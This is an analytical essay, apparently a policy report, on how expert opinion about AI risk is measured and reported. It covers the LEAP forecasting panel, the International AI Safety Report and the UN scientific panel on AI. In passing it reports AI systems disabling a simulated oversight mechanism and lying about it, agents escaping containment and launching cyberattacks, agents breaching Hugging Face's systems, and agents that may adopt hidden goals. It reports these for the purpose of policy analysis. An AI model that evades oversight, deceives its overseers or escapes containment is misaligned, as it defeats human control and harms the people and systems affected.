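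Analysts also make choices after the answers come in. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 40%. The average is 57% and the median is 40%, so an analyst would report that experts think the milestone is more likely than not by 2040 only when using the average.

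### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 and plans to run for three years. It regularly puts new questions to a standing panel of experts, as well as to superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and the public. *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

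Two rounds from 2026 are most directly relevant to risk. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers April and May, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers May and June. The table gives group medians, except in the last row, which gives the share of each group.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
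| Year when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Medians like these show how groups differ, but not how much the experts disagree with one another. In 2025, the institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less.

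The panel's main report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the rest to uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. If ten experts all give an event a 50% chance, they agree completely that nobody knows whether it will happen. If five say 0% and five say 100%, the average is the same, but half of them are badly wrong, and an official has reason to ask what each side thinks the other has missed.

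The institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals at nearly all the work in every desk job, and costs at most five times as much as they do. The panel's median expert expects AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those dates show how unsure a typical expert is, but are easily mistaken for a measure of how much the experts disagree.

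The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers only 80% likely. An even chance of AGI by 2050 on that assumption becomes about a 40% chance overall, so the date at which experts think AGI more likely than not is somewhat later. This calculation is rough, since the two medians may come from different people. The institute asked when more than half of its panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist, so an expert who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date.

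The institute has misdescribed a question of this kind. *Introducing LEAP* first presented 23% as the probability experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of panellists would later say that progress had been rapid. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected the post after a reader pointed out the error.

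### Where the experts converge

The panel's experts agree most about the direction of the risk, which they think would rise if AI progressed faster. The institute described a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. It then asked for the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the increase to governments and society having less time to adapt.

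The experts also agree that AI will be very important. On average, they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would rank at least as high as electricity on a ten-point scale of how much technologies change society. About two-thirds expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and the public agrees.

Experts agree much less about timing and the worst outcomes. The panel's 10% figure for a catastrophe by 2100 can't be compared directly with the 5% from the 2023 survey, so it would be a mistake to report that experts' estimate of the danger has doubled. An AI that permanently took power from humans without killing anyone would count in the 2023 survey but not in the panel's question. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, but that the survivors recovered from, would count only in the panel's. The panel's figure also assumes rapid progress.

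### Agreement is not accuracy

Forecasts can be checked to see whether experts who agreed were also right. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that they had been about right overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast had AI solving 40% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and it solved 40.7%. But forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use.

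Since then AI has mostly moved faster than the experts expected. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, a writer on AI who had joined LEAP, expected faster progress than most panellists did. He predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

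The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, found by its AI agents. The LEAP experts who put the chance at 60% by 2040 came closer, but their question was easier because it also counted substantial help from AI.

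Even broad agreement can mislead, as a forecast about software tasks shows. In spring 2026 experts, superforecasters and the public all expected that the longest task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year would take a person three to four hours. These groups have little in common and nobody coerced them, so their agreement comes close to meeting Tucker's conditions. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. By October Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track.

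The three groups probably agreed because they were extrapolating from the same few published measurements. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a well-known mathematical argument for trusting majorities, the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right if, roughly, each member is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently. AI experts answer surveys separately, but they read the same papers and watch the same trends, so their errors are not independent. If the trend speeds up, nearly all their forecasts will be too slow.

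For the same reason, Todd's long list of misses is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the forecasts went wrong because progress sped up after 2024 and forecasters weren't sure the faster trend would last, so the list may amount to one mistake repeated on many tests. The period is also short. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment yet, so an official shouldn't assume that everything will happen a few years earlier than experts forecast. People who underestimated what AI can do may be accurate about how slowly companies and governments change.

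The error probably carries over in one place. Experts think a catastrophe is about five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, so those who have underestimated the speed of progress should, by their own reasoning, now be more worried than they were.

### What the Owls would add

LEAP does more of the Owls' job than any single survey because it questions the same experts repeatedly and reports what they believe, often with the spread of their answers. But governments are free to ignore it, and it collects forecasts instead of studying the communities that make them.

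The Owls would have to work out whose answers count on each question. More than a third of the experts in LEAP's second round worked at policy think tanks, and fewer than a quarter were computer scientists. That mixture is sensible for a question about whether governments will restrict AI releases, but less suitable for the question about the Millennium Prize problems, which also calls for mathematicians. They were not one of the panel's four groups. The AI Impacts surveys, like any general poll of AI researchers, include people outside the core set. The Owls would identify a core set for each question and report its answers next to everyone else's. The choice of experts would matter little if the two were similar, but if they differed, the official would learn something that is not visible in the overall median.

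Bodies that report expert consensus would also have to find out why experts disagree. LEAP makes a good start by collecting written reasons. Some forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity because smaller disasters would first frighten governments into acting. Others were less confident that governments would act. So part of the disagreement is about politics, and more experiments on AI models won't settle that part. Experts also drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model. Some took it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon step in. Others argued that governments won't need to step in if companies hold back on their own.

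But a written reason includes only what the respondent chose to type. An interviewer who knew the field could ask the optimist which disaster would be frightening enough, and then ask the pessimist whether that disaster would change their mind. The two might turn out to agree about AI and differ only over how governments had responded to past disasters.

Finally, the Owls would need to know whether opinion is changing. Repeated surveys of different people don't show this reliably. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer. The questions were nearly identical, but AI Impacts had widened its sample from two publication venues to six, so some of the change may have come from asking different people.

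LEAP can separate the two. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters were asked again how important AI would be by 2040 on the ten-point scale, about nine months after their first forecast. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of all participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer, and the rest moved further, 15% up and 11% down.

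The most interesting people are those who lowered their forecasts by more than a point during months in which AI mostly beat expectations. They may have seen obstacles that the others missed or answered carelessly the first time, and the Owls would phone them to find out.

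## The International AI Safety Report compared with the Owls

No government has set up the Owls. The nearest thing for officials who deal with AI is probably the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the research for governments without recommending specific policies. Collins and Evans have not applied their proposal to the Report, and nobody else seems to have done so, so the verdicts below extend their ideas. The Report synthesizes the evidence well and describes expert opinion, but it rarely shows how many experts hold each opinion, and no government has to respond to it.

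### How the Report is made

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support the Report. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), the UN climate panel's work inspired it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report, founded Mila, a Montreal research institute. The British government commissioned the Report, and its AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, according to a press release from the chair's office, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In practice the AI Security Institute shares the job with Mila, which employs five of the 14 secretariat staff.

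The 2026 edition lists 33 writers besides the Chair, Yoshua Bengio. Judging by the affiliations they gave, 18 work at universities or academic institutes, 12 at think tanks and similar research organisations, and one at a British government research agency. The other two are independent. None listed an employer that builds leading AI models.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers and the Chair decide which comments to incorporate, so no reviewer has a veto. Governments nominate most members of the advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy. Governments have much more power over the UN climate panel, because they approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.

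Bengio and the writers share full discretion over the content, but he also has "ultimate responsibility" for it. The published account of the process doesn't explain what happens if he and the writers disagree.

The number of experts involved in the Report is easy to misread. Mila described all 96 experts behind the first full edition as nominees of governments and international organisations, but only the 33 members of the advisory panel were. The introduction to the 2026 edition counts "over 100 independent experts" as part of the writing team, although most of them only advised or reviewed. Both editions also carry a disclaimer that the text may not represent the views of any particular contributor, so officials shouldn't assume that everyone counted agrees with the Report.

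### Two editions and two updates

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, came out in January 2025, after an interim version in May 2024. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could keep up with the field, and they began to publish shorter "key updates" between editions. The *First key update* (2025), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates to 15 October, covers capabilities. The *Second Key Update* (2025), from November, covers safeguards and risk management.

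The February 2026 edition had 33 writers, 13 of whom had also worked on the first. It narrowed the scope to risks from the most capable systems, and added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). No further key update seems to have followed, so in December 2026 the newest edition describes evidence at least a year old.

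### Evidence without peer review

The International AI Safety Report doesn't require its sources to have passed peer review, because AI research moves too fast. The 2025 edition lists six signs of quality to look for instead. Researchers should make an original contribution, deal thoroughly with earlier work, discuss objections in good faith, explain their methods, and point out the limits of those methods, and other scientists should consider the work influential.

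Elective modernists should like most of this list, because four of the six signs concern how researchers behave and none requires their conclusions to be right. Influence is a more doubtful sign, because a test result from a famous company will probably influence other scientists more than equally careful work by an unknown group. The International AI Safety Report does seem to mark company sources with an asterisk, so readers can see when evidence about a model comes from the company that built it.

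Not requiring peer review seems sensible, because the requirement would have excluded many of the most recent tests of AI models. The writers select from written work, which is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a consensus, because AI researchers settle many questions in conversation, as gravitational-wave physicists did with Weber's claims. The writers hear some of these conversations because they belong to the field, but they describe no procedure for recording them.

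### Reporting what experts believe

The 2025 International AI Safety Report aims to identify areas of scientific consensus as well as disagreements and gaps. In places it reports agreement just as the Owls would. It describes a broad consensus that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. It also reports general agreement that the risk of publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone could use to run it, should be judged against the risk that already exists from other models and technologies.

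The contributors were also candid about their own divisions, writing that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them. This is to be expected, given who was involved. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned about extreme risks, and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually.

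The tone had changed by the 2026 edition, a year later. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its contributors differ over how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether safeguards will be good enough. But they report "a high degree of convergence" on three core findings: capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and risk management is improving but insufficient.

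An official could easily read too much into this. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction can accept all three findings, and so can someone who worries only about fraud. The contributors agree about the direction things are moving, but they disagree about most of what a government would want to know before deciding whether to license AI models. The International AI Safety Report also doesn't explain how its writers measured the convergence, and its account of the process mentions no vote or survey of contributors.

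The Report therefore only partly passes the test of reporting agreement. Most of the text describes what studies found, and readers have to infer what experts think of the findings. Bommasani, one of the Report's writers, called it the best synthesis available. That praise isn't independent, but it seems fair. Few officials could find and read this much research on their own. The Owls would still have to ask experts for their views.

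### Loss of control

The passages on loss of control show how hard it is to tell from the report how strong each side is. The 2025 edition describes three groups of experts. One considers loss of control within the next several years implausible, another considers it likely, and the third considers it a risk of modest likelihood that deserves attention because it could be so severe.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe only two groups of experts and give no time frame. One group considers loss of control implausible, while the other thinks it likely enough to merit attention, given how severe it could be. The experts who thought it likely no longer have their own group. They might have changed their minds, but Bengio and colleagues probably merged two groups to save space. A minister comparing the editions couldn't tell which had happened, and might wrongly conclude that experts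 had become less worried.

Neither passage gives the size of any group. "Some experts" could be a twentieth of the field or more than half of it. The 2026 edition cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible, and four for the view that they are implausible. These counts reflect only which works the writers chose to cite, not how many experts hold each view. The 2023 survey of AI authors had better figures and, despite its problems, shows that more than a handful of researchers are worried.

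The International AI Safety Report is better at explaining why experts disagree. It treats a system's abilities, its behaviour and its deployment as three separate conditions for loss of control, and reviews the evidence on each. In one laboratory experiment, for example, models told to achieve a goal at all costs disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. The report notes that such behaviour appears in particular laboratory settings, and that models usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

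This careful work would help the Owls write good questions. They could ask specialists about each condition separately, and might find that two people who disagree about extinction agree about what today's models can do. The International AI Safety Report says that experts disagree about which abilities an AI system would need to escape control, but it doesn't say whether most of them lean towards a short list or a long one.

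### What AI will be able to do by 2030

On future capabilities Bengio and colleagues give more away. They use four scenarios from the OECD:

- **Progress stalls.** AI systems in 2030 quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable.
- **Progress slows.** They are useful assistants that struggle to learn new skills.
- **Progress continues.** They are expert collaborators that can do many professional tasks lasting a month.
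- **Progress accelerates.** They match or surpass people at cognitive tasks.

The International AI Safety Report calls all four scenarios plausible and says there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. That is a rough grade of agreement, and more than it gives for loss of control. But the report doesn't rank the scenarios or say how many experts favour each. In its introduction, it says that most experts expect AI to continue to improve, which suggests that few expect progress to stall. A reader who turned straight to the scenarios would miss this and might give stalling as much weight as the others.

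The International AI Safety Report gives numbers where others had already asked experts for them. In one pilot study, the median probability that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. In another study, by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an even chance of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. AI has already passed that score, though perhaps on a different mix of problems. This is hardly a fault in the report, since a forecast can be reported accurately and still turn out to be wrong.

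But these are medians, which don't show whether experts are split, so the Report mostly fails to grade the strength of agreement. A reader can often tell that experts disagree, but seldom whether a majority or a minority holds a particular view.

The Report's organisers could improve on this with little extra work. They already have over 100 experts reading drafts, and could ask each to answer twenty questions in private, then print the spread of answers beside the text. These experts aren't a random sample of AI researchers, so the results shouldn't be presented as representative of the field. But readers would learn whether "some experts" meant five contributors or fifty. The Forecasting Research Institute could put the same questions to its own panel, which would show whether the contributors' answers were unusual.

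### Who studies the experts

The Owls would include people who study how scientists come to agree. It is hard to check how many such people work on the Report because its contributor lists give institutions rather than disciplines. Going by their careers, about 17 of the 24 senior advisers listed in the 2026 edition are computer scientists or engineers. The others are an economist, a political scientist, a sociologist and four people who work on law or policy.

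The sociologist is Alondra Nelson, who has studied how people use genetic ancestry tests and would be a plausible candidate for the Owls. But her role as a senior adviser is to review drafts. As far as the published process shows, nobody has asked her to find out how AI researchers form their opinions.

The writers come from a wider range of fields than the senior advisers. Several study policy, and at least two, Carina Prunkl and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, trained as philosophers. None appears to specialise in how scientific communities reach agreement. The closest is Bommasani, a computer scientist who has written about how AI researchers might form a consensus.

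The Report fails this test, though some contributors could probably do the work if it were part of their task. The failure matters most when the writers report broad consensus in their own field, because readers have to trust their impression of what colleagues think, and Collins and Evans doubt that scientists are good at forming such impressions. To fix this, a few sociologists would need time to interview researchers, especially those the writers rarely meet, instead of only reading drafts.

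### Distance from governments

The Report does best on independence from decision-makers. In the foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that the British government's agreement to the scientists' complete independence was important to him. Governments can comment through their nominees, but they can't change the text unless the writers agree.

The Report still has ties to one government, which commissioned it, employs nine of its 14 secretariat staff and owns the copyright. The secretariat provides operational support, but people who organise reviews and deadlines can affect a text without writing any of it. The AI Security Institute also tests AI models, and the Report's passage on loss of control uses its results, for example on how well models could obtain computing power to copy themselves. Nothing suggests that the institute has slanted the text, but several funders would be safer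 than one, and a secretariat outside government would be safer still.

The advisory panel also includes many officials. In 2025 at least a dozen of the 30 national nominees worked for a ministry or another government office. These officials probably know what governments need to understand, but when they comment on a draft, it is hard to tell whether they speak as experts or for their employers.

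In 2025 one of these nominees was Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The second key update, published that November, still listed 30 countries on the panel. The 2026 edition, published in February, listed 29, without the United States. Bengio said the American government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether the government objected to the content or was just leaving another international effort, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The 2026 edition's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate, since the panel included 29 countries and three organisations, but it makes the change easy to miss.

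Bengio regretted the decision because he thought more consensus around the world is better. Consensus among governments does help them negotiate, but it would hardly matter to the Owls, because a government's refusal to sign doesn't change what specialists think. At least ten of the 33 writers and nine of the senior advisers still worked at American institutions. If the United States asked for changes and didn't get them, its withdrawal would be good evidence that the writers are independent, but nobody has published what, if anything, it asked for.

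### The Chair as an advocate

Bengio has strong views on some questions that the Report describes neutrally. He is scientific director of LawZero, which works on safer kinds of AI, and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) notes. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026), he called the dangers "real and imminent". He said that governments should license frontier AI and require liability insurance, and that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.

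That same month, Bengio spoke at a meeting at UN headquarters, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). He said that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), it is "almost certain" that some systems will be smart enough to get through our defences.

Readers may suspect that a Chair with these opinions makes the Report more alarming than the evidence warrants, but no critic seems to have published an objection to this double role.

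The 2026 text gives this suspicion little support. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the abilities to cause loss of control, and they describe the scenarios as hypothesised. Bengio's "almost certain" is also less of a departure than it sounds, because it applies only if nobody solves alignment. There was also new evidence by September, and the speech opened with it: in recent months, AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks on their own. Other contributors may have become more worried for the same reason, but without a new edition an official can't tell whether many of them share Bengio's view.

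Two details are more awkward. The International AI Safety Report spends several pages on how AI might escape control, but only half a sentence on the sceptics' reasons, which are that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Some imbalance is natural, since researchers publish more about how a disaster could happen than about why it won't. The report also lists AI systems that make predictions without acting as agents among promising safeguards. LawZero was set up to pursue this approach, which belongs on the list, but the passage doesn't mention the connection.

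Since Collins and Evans let the same person work in both phases of a decision, Bengio may chair a technical review in February and campaign for licences in September. The 2025 edition has a good example of how to keep the two roles apart. After the writers had finished, OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model. Bengio discussed them in a separate "Chair's note", so readers could see that the opinions were his. In it he admitted that until recently he had thought one of these results out of reach.

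The Owls would probably need a stricter rule. If they excluded members from disputes in which they had taken a side, Bengio couldn't have the final say on the loss-of-control passage. Hinton, Russell and Narayanan couldn't review it either, which would be a loss, because they know the arguments better than almost anyone. A milder rule would give the final say on that passage to two people who disagree about the risk, and let them print their differences where they couldn't agree on a wording.

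### Companies as reviewers

Bengio also told the Security Council that the world needs "true scientific independence from the companies". Yet the Report's 2026 edition lists 18 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 2025 edition listed 14, including China's Zhipu but not OpenAI. No Chinese company appears in the 2026 list.

It makes sense to ask AI companies for comments because they know things about their models that nobody else knows and can spot factual mistakes. They also cannot insist on changes. Bengio and colleagues still write that current safeguards are insufficient and that competition can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risks. Companies would presumably have preferred to soften both statements.

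But outsiders can't check what the companies asked for, because the review comments don't appear to be public. The UN climate panel publishes its reviewers' comments along with the replies. If the Report's secretariat did the same, it would remove most of the reason for suspicion and show where the American government and other nominees had objected.

The 2026 edition had 30 civil-society reviewers, who should act as a counterweight, but five of these organisations also employed one of the report's writers. One of the five, SaferAI, employed a chapter lead. People can criticise a colleague's draft honestly, but their criticism is a weaker check than a stranger's.

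### Whether governments must respond

Governments asked for the Report, but they never promised to respond to it. The organisers timed the 2025 edition for a summit in Paris and the 2026 edition for one in India, and ministers from Britain and the host countries wrote forewords. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in 2026 that the effort would "build trust, enable adoption", which is a political hope and doesn't commit Britain to anything. Ministers can ignore the Report without breaking any rule, so it clearly fails the requirement that politicians acknowledge its findings.

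Under Weinel's rule, politicians may reject expert advice but may not misdescribe it. If governments adopted this rule, the 2026 edition would already be enough to rule out some statements, such as that all serious experts dismiss loss of control. But a minister could still truthfully say that experts disagree, whether they wanted to do nothing or to license every large model.

The rule would require more of governments if the Report graded agreement on narrower questions. For example, if nine-tenths of specialists thought that a certain safety test was easy for models to cheat, a minister who relied on that test couldn't claim that the experts were divided. A duty to respond would therefore achieve little until the writers report agreement more precisely. It also wouldn't cover the United States, which hasn't signed the latest edition. The duty would matter most there, because most of the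 leading AI companies are American.

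## The United Nations panel and other proposed bodies

The United Nations has its own body to advise governments on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments asked the panel's 40 experts to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses. The experts must write a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The resolution does not mention consensus or disagreement, but in their preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the panel's members (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describe their mandate as documenting both, which is part of the Owls' job.

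The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote in August 2025, but choosing the members was more contentious. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine objected to a Russian member.

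A government would find it hard to pack this panel as Mbeki packed his, because the General Assembly voted on a complete list and no country or employer may have more than two members. But the selection rules balance regions and genders rather than opinions, so a panel from 37 countries could still have very few members who doubt that AI might escape human control, or very few who fear it. Nobody seems to have published how the members' views compare with those of other specialists.

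Most of the panel's members are AI researchers. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, chairs it with Yoshua Bengio. She said at the launch that the members also included doctors, physicists, economists and a philosopher. Such a group can discuss jobs and health better than machine-learning researchers could alone. But none of the members appears to specialise in how scientists reach agreement, so the panel fails that test, like the International AI Safety Report.

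### How forty people agreed

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its report about three months later, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The members write that the text represents "a broad consensus" among them, and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". They don't mention a vote or a survey, and they don't rate their level of agreement on each finding.

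In the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch, Ressa says that with 40 scientists "you have to make them agree", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The process she describes is consensus formation. She also called the result "the minimum we all agree on", which doesn't fit the disclaimer. If members didn't have to endorse every point, some findings may have had the support of only most of them, and an official can't tell which ones.

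Negotiation tends to remove strong claims, whether alarming or reassuring, so the report's final text doesn't show whether the members are privately more or less worried than it suggests. Ressa concluded that they are at least as worried as the text indicates. That would follow if only alarming claims had been hard to agree on, but a sentence saying that loss of control is unlikely would presumably have caused just as much argument.

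The members report disagreement best when they write about the economy. Cautious forecasters expect AI to add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Others expect it to raise GDP by 5–7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The members cite a large survey of economists, AI researchers and other forecasters, which found that most of the disagreement remains even when everyone assumes the same rate of AI progress. The experts disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI.

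The Owls should find this out, because a finance minister can use it to decide which research to fund. But it appears in a footnote, and at the launch Bengio told a reporter nearly the opposite. He said that when economists disagree, it is typically because they have different views of where AI is going. He may have had other economists in mind. A minister who believed him would commission forecasts of AI capabilities instead of the labour market studies that the footnote supports.

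Elsewhere the members report less of the range of opinion. Their list of possible trajectories for AI runs from larger models in the short term to self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration" in the long term. They mention shortages of energy and data but include no scenario in which progress stalls. Bengio gave reporters a wider range, saying that companies could stop making progress next month, although he saw no evidence of a plateau.

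The main passage on loss of control states that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more agency. It doesn't mention the experts who consider loss of control implausible, though the International AI Safety Report does. The members also list seven areas in which they can't yet draw confident conclusions, including employment and how far AI could help people outside governments make biological weapons. Loss of control isn't on the list, which may mean little because they call these areas examples, but a reader could easily think the question is more settled than it is.

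The panel therefore does more synthesizing and forming of consensus than reporting. A private poll of contributors would improve the International AI Safety Report. A similar poll of the panel would be even easier because it has only 40 members, and it would show officials what "broad consensus" meant.

### "Do not wait"

The launch on 1 July is a good test of whether the UN can keep the technical and political phases separate. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres told governments "Do not wait" and "The science is here". He then handed over to the co-chairs "in full respect for the Panel's independence" and left before they spoke.

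Several reporters asked the co-chairs for recommendations, and both refused. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, and defended "a clean separation between the scientific part and the policy part". The UN had created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others, to discuss policy. Bengio described the separation as one between truth and preferences. This is closer to the old division between facts and values than to Collins and Evans's two sets of values, but both lead to much the same rule in practice.

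Guterres did nothing wrong by urging governments to hurry, since he is a political figure and presented the message as his own conclusion. But Collins and Evans object when politicians present a political choice as a technical necessity, and "The science is here" comes close to that. The members had just described an evidence dilemma, in which governments can act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Science can't determine which mistake governments should prefer. Guterres could have said that the evidence was incomplete and that he would rather act too early than too late.

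The panel's press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) separates the phases less well than the briefing did. It presents the panel's findings alongside a plea from Guterres to act "without delay". Ressa, speaking as co-chair, adds that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" are too high, but how much risk is acceptable is a question for the political phase. Ressa was more careful at the briefing, where she said she wasn't speaking as a chair before making a remark about citizens putting pressure on their governments.

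The report itself also goes beyond describing the evidence and recommends policy. It says that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and says that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help". These may all be good ideas, but when a UN panel suggests giving the UN more to do, a sceptical government will wonder whether the suggestion came from the evidence.

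Conditional sentences would fix most of this. The members could write that *if* governments want early warning of dangerous failures, they will need companies to report incidents, and say how strongly specialists agree. A government with different priorities could then accept the finding and still decline to act.

### The Hugging Face brief and the conflict-of-interest dispute

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI showed both how to separate the phases and how hard it is to keep them separate. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel assessed the incident in its first thematic brief, one of the shorter documents it may publish between annual reports. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that the brief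 distinguishes what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do later. The members don't predict a severe loss of control, but they also don't treat their uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

That is careful technical work, but the release also states that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". In the UN that phrase usually refers to the work of the Security Council, which Bengio addressed two days later. The UN's news service ran the story as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The headline is reasonable, since the release quotes a panel member saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", but it attributes a policy demand to a panel that isn't supposed to make any.

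The release gives two possible explanations for the incident. One is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the other is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. Both could be true, but they call for different responses, since better cybersecurity wouldn't correct an agent's goals. The Owls would ask specialists how much of the incident each explanation accounts for, and how many of them would expect it to happen again if companies fixed only their security. The release doesn't include these estimates. The panel published the brief in an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered in New York, so the leaders had it in time, but other experts had less opportunity to check it.

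Four days later, Ahmed (2026) challenged the panel's independence in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleging that it had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. Such ties, if they exist, wouldn't show that anyone had slanted the findings. The UN's rules make the allegation harder to judge. Donors' contributions to the panel must be public, and members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't provide for public access to those disclosures. Publishing them would be an easy improvement.

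Some ties are clear from members' jobs. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main positions are at large American technology companies. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds that governments never gave the panel rules of procedure. Its chairs have to write the rules and then apply them. They could bar members from discussions of their own employers, as the Owls might, but nobody has told them to.

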